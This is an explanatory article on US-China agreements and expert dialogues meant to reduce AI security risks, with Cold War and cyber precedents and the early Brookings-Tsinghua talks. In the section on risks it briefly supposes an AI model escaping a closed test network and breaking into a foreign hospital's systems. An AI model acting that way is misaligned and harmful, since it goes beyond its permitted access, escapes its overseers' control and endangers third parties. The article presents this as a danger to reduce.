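# Agreements to reduce national security risks from AI, and the expert talks that prepare them

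## Kinds of agreement and kinds of dialogue

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI), according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement had no published text, and in the following days neither government explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

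It is one of the few steps that governments competing over AI have taken to reduce the dangers the technology poses to all of them. The United States and China lead the field, and most bilateral agreements are between them. Their officials first met formally on AI in Geneva in May 2024, by which time experts from the two countries had been meeting unofficially for more than four years. Much of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since September 2026 the US government has also called AI "super intelligence", or SI, in these dealings, a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

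### Three groups of risk

Military accidents and escalation are one group of risks that the agreements address. Armed forces in both countries are building AI into sensors, drones and command systems, and any of these can fail. An autonomous drone might misidentify a target and fire on another country's patrol boat. That country's government would have no quick way to tell whether the attack was ordered or caused by a software fault. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper with replies from American and Chinese experts, describes how such an incident may escalate. The country that was attacked responds, perhaps with AI-enabled weapons of its own, and each further use of these weapons creates another chance of a fault.

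Non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government, could misuse the same technology. A terrorist cell might use a frontier model to design a pathogen and plan its release. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in expert talks with China, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries worry about this and about hackers using AI.

An AI system may also act outside human control when nobody intends any harm. A company might use a model to look for weaknesses in a closed test network, and the model might find a way out and break into a hospital's computers in another country. That country's government could see this as an attack from a rival's territory, so a failure of control can turn into a military crisis.

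The two governments' interests align more closely on some of these risks than on others. Neither loses anything if a terrorist fails to make a pathogen, but a limit on armed drones requires each side to give up something it wants, and may be worth accepting only if the rival also complies.

### From statement to treaty

Agreements between governments vary in how strictly they bind the parties. An agreement's value to a rival depends on what each party gives up, how the other would detect a breach, and what the consequences would be.

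The least demanding agreement is a parallel statement, in which two governments declare the same policy and neither makes its conduct depend on the other's. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made one in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Each side gave up only an option it did not want. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) observe in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy itself.

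A breach would be very hard to notice, because nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and communications through which a state orders and releases nuclear weapons, is among the things that governments guard most closely. "Human control" means that a person, not an AI system, makes a given decision and has a real chance to decide otherwise. An outsider will also struggle to establish that this chance is real. In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the expert talks, distinguishes between systems in which a person must approve each action, systems that a person only supervises, and systems that run with no person involved. He warns that a person's approval or supervision often becomes a formality.

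If a breach were discovered, the other government would have few grounds for complaint, since it never made its own policy conditional on its rival's. An article in China-US Focus says that parallel statements generally run into problems of enforcement and verification (checking that the other party keeps an agreement). One advantage of this looseness is that neither government has much reason to drop its policy if it suspects the other of cheating, because each holds its policy for its own sake.

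A political commitment is a government's public promise to do something that is not legally binding. For example, the United States has gathered support for a declaration on the military use of AI, which War on the Rocks describes as non-binding and as the first international agreement on the subject. The Chinese, Russian and US leaders released a declaration on nuclear weapons in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), they restated the principle that a nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear danger.

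A government that signs such a text is expected to explain itself if it acts otherwise. Other governments can compare its conduct with the text, which works well enough when the promise is to hold talks but poorly when it concerns the software inside a weapon. If a government breaks its promise, others protest and trust its next promise less, but there is no court or agreed penalty.

Confidence-building measures require action as well as words. They are limited steps, such as advance notice of an exercise, that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. In the Stockholm Agreement of 1986, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact promised each other advance notice of troop movements and accepted inspections (Fraser 2012, *Track Two Diplomacy*). Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, proposes equivalents for AI in his reply to Sisson. Each side would announce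 exercises that involve drone swarms and afterwards report the safety lessons. Each would also show the other its principles and procedures for testing military AI, but not the code.

A state that promises to give notice of large drone exercises gives up some secrecy and some freedom to move unannounced. Satellites and radar can detect a large unannounced exercise, so a breach is fairly easy to notice, though they cannot show whether the drones were flying autonomously. The side that was not told will probably treat the next unexplained movement as hostile and stop announcing its own exercises.

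A notification or information-exchange agreement demands more, because it obliges a government to speak up when something has gone wrong. It needs an incident channel, an agreed line of communication for warning another government of a serious AI incident. It also needs a notification threshold, the agreed level of seriousness at which one side must warn the other. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 belongs in this category. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue behind it as one in which the two countries can notify each other of threats related to AI.

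What a party gives up is knowledge of its own weaknesses and strengths. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, work through the ways in which such disclosure can hurt, with unofficial talks in mind, and their reasoning carries over to official exchanges:

- A rival that learns of a vulnerability, for instance that the AI in a power grid fails easily, knows where to strike.
- A rival that learns of a strength, such as superior cyber defence, can invest in getting around it.
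- A rival that is less uncertain about what it faces may act more boldly.

Even advice on safety can carry risk, because some methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, including for attacks.

A government that breaks an agreement to report incidents usually does so by staying silent, and the other side finds out only if the incident becomes known some other way. A vague reporting threshold makes this worse, because the silent government can say the incident was too small to report. Once the other government discovers an unreported incident, it has little reason to report its own failures or to believe the next reassurance. China-US Focus doubts the value of a hotline for AI incidents because earlier crisis lines between Washington and Beijing worked badly. Kahl adds a newer concern, that someone could fake a message with AI, and suggests that the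 two sides agree in advance how to confirm that a voice or text is genuine.

A binding treaty with verification is at the far end of the range. The parties give up weapons or activities that they would otherwise have kept, and they let outsiders check that they have done so. Inspectors, satellites and exchanged data reveal breaches, and a government that can prove one may suspend its own obligations or withdraw. A binding treaty without inspections can fail badly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was legally binding but provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* cites the defector Ken Alibek, who recalled that Soviet officials took American defensive research as proof of a hidden offensive programme. Neither side had access to the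 other's laboratories, and the treaty provided no way to correct the mistake.

AI is harder to limit in this way than missiles are. A missile needs a launcher that a satellite can count, it has hardly any civilian use, and governments control who builds and owns it. An AI model is software that people can copy and move unseen, and a drone looks much the same with or without it. AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that repairs a bank's code may also find vulnerabilities in a foreign network. Kahl stresses that to be sure of a model's purpose, an inspector would have to see so much that the inspection would itself look like espionage. Private companies build the leading models, so no state has a monopoly to bargain with, as Edelman says in the Brookings discussion. MacCarthy and Schonander note that when a company releases a model for anyone to download,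 users can alter it without the developer's knowledge. The hardware is easier to observe, since the data centres that run large models may leave a detectable footprint.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks" by who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments. Serving officials attend on instructions from their governments, which pay for the talks and usually issue a short statement, separately or jointly. A government cannot easily disown what its delegation has agreed. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that in the earlier official talks on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, with support from the agencies for science, economic planning, the internet and industry, and that the National Security Council and the State Department led for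 Washington.

Track two means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who cannot commit their governments. According to Fraser, the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981 for informal contact between members of hostile groups or nations that might help to resolve a conflict. The longest-running track two dialogue on military AI is between the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Kahl is among the American participants, and the teams have met in third countries and, during the pandemic, by video (Brookings, 2025).

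Foundations often pay for expert talks. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser that has made or advised on grants to several such dialogues, says a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, mostly for travel, hotels, meeting rooms and briefings before and after. It argues that comfortable surroundings are worth the money because Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more candidly at dinner or in the bar. It also prefers funders from neutral countries, so that neither government mistakes the talks for an attempt to influence it.

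Participants publish little of what they say. Many meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. NCAFP, an American organiser of talks on Asian security, runs its meetings under this rule. But some dialogues release agreed results. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) resulted from four days of off-the-record discussion in Beijing and lists the members of both delegations. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published a glossary of AI terms.

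Governments can deny the results because no one present spoke for them. Edelman calls this "total deniability" and considers it a strength, because experts can explore an idea at length and officials can then adopt all, part or none of it. Officials sometimes ask a participant to raise an idea so that they can learn how the other side reacts without having proposed anything. However, even if two expert teams agree on every word of a text, their agreement binds no one. American participants also have a legal reason to be clear about their status, since the Logan Act of 1799 makes certain unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime.

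Track 1.5 lies between the two and mixes unofficial experts with serving officials who attend in a private capacity. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the officials can go beyond their governments' talking points and try out a policy before it enters the official process. Some foundations that support track two also pay for these talks, which are usually just as private. An official's presence makes a government's denial a little less convincing, but the government can still say that the official spoke for himself. In August 2026, Chinese government agencies and think tanks held a track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing with the Asia Society and other American participants, with AI on the agenda, as MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported from Chinese state television.

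In practice the line between track two and track 1.5 is blurred. Founders Pledge interviewed organisers and found that participants on both sides brief their governments afterwards, as everyone expects. Practitioners call the movement of ideas from unofficial talks into government "transfer". It can happen through a confidential briefing, a memo or a newspaper article, or when a participant later takes a government post.

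It is difficult to measure whether transfer changes what governments agree. Organisers have an incentive to claim success, and Founders Pledge, which has its own stake as a funder, concedes that their self-promotion makes some of the claims hard to judge. It cites a study of conflict mediation by the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt, who found official mediation about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial tracks supported it, but it calls this kind of evidence weak. Conflicts that are already close to settlement may attract more mediators. Two governments may also reach the same view without help from experts, so a likeness between an unofficial paper and a later official statement proves little unless someone can show how the idea passed from one to the other.

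## Cold War and cyber precedents, 1957 to 2015

Of all unofficial talks, scholars have tried hardest with the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs to show how an idea passed from experts into a treaty. At these meetings, scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first one, held in 1957 in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he had a lodge. At the time, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security policy with each other.

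The Pugwash conferences cost little and were often short of money. The American group took in $21,000 in 1964 and spent all but $500 of it, according to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, a funder's summary of research on Pugwash. The Soviet government hoped to use the meetings to promote its foreign policy, and it controlled which scientists could attend. In the United States, critics called Pugwash a Communist front.

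### How scientists argued against missile defences

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, made the fullest case for Pugwash's influence in his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999). One of his main examples is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory with missiles that shoot down incoming warheads. Each could protect two sites, and from 1974 only one. Rani tests Evangelista's account step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*.

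American scientists argued that missile defences, though they look harmless, would speed up the arms race and make a crisis more dangerous. If one country built a large system of interceptors, its rival's cheapest response would be to build more warheads until enough of them could get through. Interceptors also cope better with the ragged retaliation of a country that has already lost many of its missiles than with a full first strike. If both countries had interceptors, whichever fired first would gain an advantage, so each would have a reason not to wait in a crisis.

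Soviet scientists did not accept this at first. American participants "worked hard to persuade them" (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). The best evidence that they succeeded is that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. Rani thinks much of the persuading happened at the smaller gatherings, but the scientists would not have known each other well enough to hold them without the main conferences.

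How the scientists' ideas reached the Soviet leadership is harder to document. Pugwash participants had personal and institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, to the prime minister and to the commission that handled arms control. Soviet leaders also followed the discussions. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defences and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and the leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a bilateral offshoot of Pugwash. But there is very little evidence that any scientist made the case for limits to a leader directly. Soviet leaders later used the scientists' reasoning in public and with the Americans, though they may have done so only to show that they were ready to negotiate.

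Even if the scientists did reach the leadership, their advice may not have changed its decision. American officials were making the same argument before and during the negotiations. Brezhnev wanted some kind of arms control agreement, and the Soviet leaders may already have concluded that an effective defence was technically out of reach, in which case they gave up nothing of value. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that they still had hopes for the technology and needed persuading. She nevertheless calls the case a proof of concept that track two can have very large effects. As one reader of her study objected, that is generous if there is an even chance that the leaders would have signed anyway. She also chose Pugwash because it was a likely success, so the case is some evidence of what unofficial talks can achieve at their best, but very little evidence of what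 they usually achieve.

Her findings are more useful for understanding how the meetings had influence. Pugwash gave Soviet scientists repeated chances to hear and question the argument against missile defences from people whose sincerity they had come to trust. The scientists then had access to leaders who were already inclined to sign an agreement. Pugwash did not invent the argument, and neither government used the conferences to share information about its plans.

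### The test ban and the people who took office

The other treaty that historians most often connect with Pugwash is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allowed nuclear tests only underground. The American and Soviet governments had argued for years over inspections, because an underground explosion can resemble an earthquake. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, scientists from both countries jointly suggested sealed automatic seismometers, or "black boxes", which would record tremors without foreign inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea that December. The idea's route from experts to government is unusually clear, but the final treaty did not need black boxes, because the governments avoided the inspection problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

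*The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy* (Pietrobon, 2016) examines another unofficial channel to the same treaty besides Pugwash. Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried messages between President John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev.

Some of the experts who discussed these questions later held office. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) lists members of an arms control seminar that Harvard and MIT ran around 1960, including McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger, both later national security advisers, and Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser. The American seminar was separate from Pugwash, but some people took part in both. Wiesner and another seminar member, Walt Rostow, attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960, weeks before they joined Kennedy's administration. On the Soviet side, Mikhail Gorbachev later told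 Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. When experts take office, they bring their ideas with them, so nobody has to persuade a minister from outside, but it also becomes nearly impossible to tell which conversation the ideas came from.

Historians are cautious about Pugwash's influence. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) consider it arguable that Pugwash influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and say only that it "may" have influenced policy directly. Many of the relevant documents are still secret. In *Pugwash literature review*, Rubinson (2019) adds that the conferences' privacy hampers research. Evangelista gained access to the Soviet archives, but he told an interviewer in 1994 that they held less than one might hope, according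 to notes published by Russian Peace and Democracy.

In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet Pugwash group, credited its proposals with six agreements, including the test ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. He was writing to justify continued government support, so his account does not prove that the proposals led to the agreements.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

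During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Khrushchev took most of a day to reach Kennedy through the embassy, the telegraph and the translators. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line. The original link used a pair of teleprinters, not a red telephone. A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki joined them, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Each government wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, which gave leaders time to think and avoided misreadings of tone of voice. Operators tested the line every hour, so it was always staffed.

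The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the area. A Soviet commander might otherwise have mistaken the flights for the start of an intervention. This is reasonable evidence that the hotline worked as intended, but nobody can count the misunderstandings it prevented, and both leaders wanted to keep out of the war anyway.

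### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. The Soviet navy sent intelligence ships built like trawlers into American carrier groups, pilots flew low over the other side's ships, and in 1967 warships collided in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. After two rounds of talks, the US Secretary of the Navy, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

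It set these rules for the two navies on and above the high seas:

- Ships take steps to avoid collision and keep out of the other side's formations.
- They avoid manoeuvres in areas of heavy sea traffic.
- Ships on surveillance stay at a safe distance from whatever they are watching.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, and do not shine searchlights at the other side's bridge.
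- Ships and aircraft do not hinder operations such as flights from a carrier.
- Both navies use standard signals, so that a captain can tell the other ship what he is about to do.

The Soviet side wanted the agreement to fix minimum distances. The US Navy refused, preferring general rules of conduct, and the Soviets conceded on the understanding that the two sides could revisit the question. They have never settled it, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* records that the agreement left out submarines at American insistence.

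Complaints went through the naval attachés in the two embassies, and the navies met every year to review them, which kept disputes among sailors. The historian David Winkler regards both the attaché channel and the annual meetings as essential to the agreement's survival, according to McKinney's 2019 review of Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*. At the first annual review, the heads of delegation, Admirals Weinel and Alekseyev, got on well, and the two sides extended the agreement to merchant ships, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016).

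*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing the 1980 review meeting in Moscow. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the United States counted eight violations by Soviet ships and aircraft around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. A Pentagon legal adviser argued against a delay because the Soviets might call it a breach of the agreement and insist on renegotiating, and because the meeting was the place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. This somewhat hurt their hosts, who repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

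The most quoted figure for the agreement's success comes from Pedrozo (2012), who writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. But a 1972 study covered only 79 incidents over six years, about 13 a year, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Russian Spy Ship Off Delaware Brings Back Cold War Memories* (2017). Either the two counts define incidents differently, or the study included only some of them. McKinney notes that Winkler relies almost entirely on American sources, so nobody knows whether Soviet records would show the same fall. Part of the fall may also be due to American forces leaving Vietnam in 1973, because the war had brought the two fleets close together.

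Evidence about particular complaints is more persuasive than the totals. In 1983 the Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, his officers raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed the way their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Holmes (2014) objects that agreements of this kind largely repeat existing rules of the sea and amount to a diplomatic promise not to provoke. He is right about much of the text, but if the rules were mostly old, the improvement probably owes a good deal to the new yearly meeting, at which each navy had to account for its captains' conduct.

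The agreement covered only the high seas, so it did not apply when Soviet vessels rammed two American warships in 1988. The warships had sailed into waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. At that summer's review the senior American delegate, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such voyages were needlessly provocative and advised Washington to back off. In 1989 the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of passage, and the United States stopped demonstrating it there. In recent years the review has restrained Russian pilots much less. In February 2017 one flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea, at a height of 300 feet and a speed of more than 500 knots. The agreement nevertheless survives, and experts later proposed a version of it for autonomous systems.

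### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It prevents anyone without the code, such as a thief or a rebellious officer, from arming the weapon. The United States developed these locks for its own arsenal and then shared the technology with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

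RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares this with the cases of China and Pakistan, where circumstances also tended to favour sharing the locks but cooperation did not follow. American and Soviet experts had a history of contact, but the United States had little with Chinese or Pakistani specialists, and RAND concludes that this held cooperation back. RAND advises starting talks with Chinese AI specialists early, even without ambitious goals, so that the relationships exist if the United States later wants to cooperate.

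Three cases are too few to establish this firmly, and RAND offers another explanation for one of them. American policymakers feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would feel able to keep them closer to readiness for use, which would raise the overall danger. They might have refused for that reason however well the specialists knew each other. There is also little evidence of what the locks achieved in the Soviet Union, because unauthorized use that never happened leaves no record, and outsiders cannot inspect how the Soviet military used what it learned.

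RAND expects a similar difficulty with AI. A test of how well a model can help with hacking could also serve to train a model to hack, and an army would be more willing to put a more reliable model into a weapon. RAND therefore considers it safer to start with subjects such as risk management and incident reporting than with technical methods. It points out that Chinese AI regulations already require some form of incident reporting, from which the United States could learn.

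### The pledge against commercial cyber theft

President Barack Obama raised hacking, especially the theft of intellectual property, when he met Xi Jinping at Sunnylands in California in 2013, as Edelman recalls in the Brookings discussion. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets, and in the summer of 2015 U.S. officials indicated that they were preparing sanctions. That September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of business secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage.

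The pledge was a narrow political commitment. It did not cover espionage for reasons of state, which both governments practise and neither would have given up. Such espionage is hard for outsiders to tell apart from commercial theft, because an intruder who copies the design of a jet engine may be working for an air force, a manufacturer or both. The two governments also agreed to hold regular meetings of senior officials about cybercrime and to set up a hotline for urgent cases.

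The best-known figures come from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its clients. In early 2013 it counted about 60 successful intrusions a month by groups based in China, and by the spring of 2016 it counted fewer than 10. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The indictments, growing public exposure of Chinese hackers and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may each have contributed. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so its figures would have fallen if hackers had become more careful, even if they had not stopped.

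In the American government's view, the improvement did not last. By late 2018, as the two countries fought over trade, a senior official of the US National Security Agency said publicly that China was breaking the pledge, and prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers with stealing business secrets. Beijing denied the accusations. China seems to have kept the pledge best while it expected to be punished for breaking it, and the United States had less left to threaten once it had imposed heavy tariffs in the trade war.

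### Lines that nobody answered

The United States and China have had their own crisis arrangements since 1998, when their defence ministries agreed to consult regularly on safety at sea. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes this as little more than an agreement "to talk about talking". On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours the US ambassador could not get a senior Chinese official to take his calls.

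The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a dedicated telephone link in 2008, but it has not solved the problem. Kurt Campbell, President Joe Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that such lines had rung for hours in empty rooms. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for one.

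None of these failures was technical. A call only helps if the person who answers knows what has happened and has permission to discuss it. Chinese officers generally have to wait for the political leadership to settle on an account of events, and until then they are safer saying nothing.

Beijing may also prefer not to answer. China objects to American surveillance near its coast, and a hotline that made each encounter less dangerous would also make the flights easier to continue. If the Americans cannot be sure of reaching anyone, they may keep further away. American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan the locks, which might have encouraged the behaviour that made them necessary.

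The US Navy attended its 1980 review in Moscow, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, because it had complaints to raise. By contrast, China cancelled the maritime safety meetings and other military talks with the United States in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. A government that treats meetings as a favour to its rival will cancel them when relations turn bad, which is when they are most useful. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 also depends on both governments being willing to answer when relations are bad.

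Adding text to the American and Chinese understandings would not have helped much because, as another U.S. Naval Institute article points out, they already contain the mechanisms that worked with Moscow. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo attributes the different results to differences between the Soviet and Chinese navies. The Soviet fleet sailed all over the world, and an agreement with the Americans brought it prestige and a relationship that the Soviet army did not have. China's navy had no comparable reach in 2012, and he feared that the United States would give it status through an agreement without getting anything in return. China's navy has since become the largest in the world by number of ships, which weakens his objection but does not resolve the dispute over surveillance.

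### What the successes had in common

The agreements that lasted served each government's own interests, so they did not require trust. Soviet admirals feared that an inexperienced young officer might start a confrontation with the Americans, and neither government wanted a rogue launch or a misread radar screen. In the cyber pledge, by contrast, China gave up something useful under threat, and the pledge broke down within a few years.

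Breaches at sea were easy to detect. A captain knew when another ship had rammed his, and his navy could raise the matter at the next review without revealing how it knew. Intrusions into a company's computers are much harder to detect and attribute. The weapon locks did not depend on detecting breaches, because a government has no reason to cheat when securing its own weapons.

The arrangements also kept both sides in regular contact in ordinary years. Operators tested the Moscow line every hour, and the same two navies met every year whether or not anything serious had happened, so in a bad year each side already had a contact with the authority to reply. The US-China lines have had the equipment but not this regular contact.

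Unofficial talks played a smaller and less regular part. Pugwash may have helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and earlier contact between specialists helped with the locks. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which has the best evidence of success, began with an official American proposal, and naval officers did the work. Unofficial experts seem to have mattered most where officials were not yet talking, or could not explore an unfamiliar argument without appearing to concede it. Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience carries over easily to China. Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders, and he asks whether Chinese scientists do. American and Soviet experts also met so rarely that both governments paid attention, whereas Americans and Chinese meet all the time.

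## The first expert talks on military AI, 2019 to 2022

By 2019 American and Chinese experts met often but seldom discussed military AI. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants, that trust between the two countries was very low and people in both capitals talked of an AI arms race. The computer program AlphaGo had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, which many people had thought one of the hardest tasks for a machine. Meserole and his colleagues feared that each government would build up its military AI in response to the other without understanding the other's intentions. They began with only two countries because they believed that norms on nuclear weapons had also taken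 hold between the superpowers before spreading.

In July 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a conference in Beijing. Afterwards Brookings proposed a dialogue on AI and national security to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. The two teams first met that October. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three meetings, each of which lasted a day. Fu and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, helped to lead these meetings.

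The first meeting took place in Beijing. For later ones the teams chose what Brookings calls neutral countries, though one of these was Germany, an American ally. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, or about one every six months, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

By January 2025, Colin Kahl had led the American team for about two years. The other Americans include former White House officials, scholars of China and a specialist in war games. The Chinese team draws on nearly 30 experts. They do not all attend every round, and they hold their own meetings between rounds.

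### How a session runs

The organisers agreed at the start to keep the meetings private, and they published little in the first few years. Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos. Meserole thinks the most useful were the ones about how AI fails. If one army believes that its rival does not understand these failures, it will expect the rival to rush untested systems into service, and it will be tempted to skimp on its own testing to keep up. The memos showed each team that the other knew the dangers. Meserole says this helped participants argue against haste, but he is a founder of the dialogue and gives no example of a decision that changed.

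Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote short imaginary crises to get people away from their prepared scripts. In some, a conventional weapon that used AI went off by accident. Others dealt with disinformation, and even the earliest set touched on nuclear weapons. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake, and neither the American nor the Chinese team had to defend its government. The teams later moved on to full games. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to understand how an AI error could lead to escalation that nobody wanted. The two teams take turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider thinks their choice of subjects shows which dangers each team fears most.

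DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes another series of US-China expert talks that used a similar method. In one exercise, a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" kills a pilot from the other country, and the government that owns the weapon blames the algorithm. The players quickly saw that nobody would believe this unless the government could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. A former senior US official who took part says the Chinese participants had come to discuss broad principles, and that the exercise persuaded them to go into detail.

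Discussing details can also cause offence. When the same group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. The Americans were astonished that he would accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident, and he asked whether that would mean "One dead American?" The former official acknowledges that the participant may have been joking.

### Targets that AI should not attack

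Fu and Allen published their essay in December 2020, after the first three meetings. They argued that the two countries should develop common norms on AI even though relations were getting worse. The experts had begun to look at what such norms might contain. According to Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, the military subjects they examined were target identification, compliance with international law, training data and system safety.

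According to Brookings, the teams had agreed by 2024 that AI-enabled weapons should respect two principles of the law of war. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians and civilian buildings, and to aim only at the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack that would probably harm civilians far more than the military gain could justify. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, summarizes the principles as "no harm to citizens", which is stricter than the law.

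Rivals can easily agree that AI weapons must not attack hospitals, because the law already forbids it and neither side gives anything up. Getting a weapon to recognise a hospital is harder. If its training images show only large city hospitals, it may not recognise a clinic in a tent. Judging proportionality is harder still, because someone must weigh likely deaths against the target's value, which changes during the battle. Outsiders would probably discover a failure only after an attack.

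### Two glossaries instead of one

Early in the talks the participants found they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, so they set up a working group on terminology. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including "unmanned systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". That August the American team published its list as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese team published its own as Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

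The teams compared the definitions that their governments already used, and offered their own where no suitable official definition existed. They chose not to write joint definitions, although the Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the result a "shared glossary" in Xu (2025), *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*.

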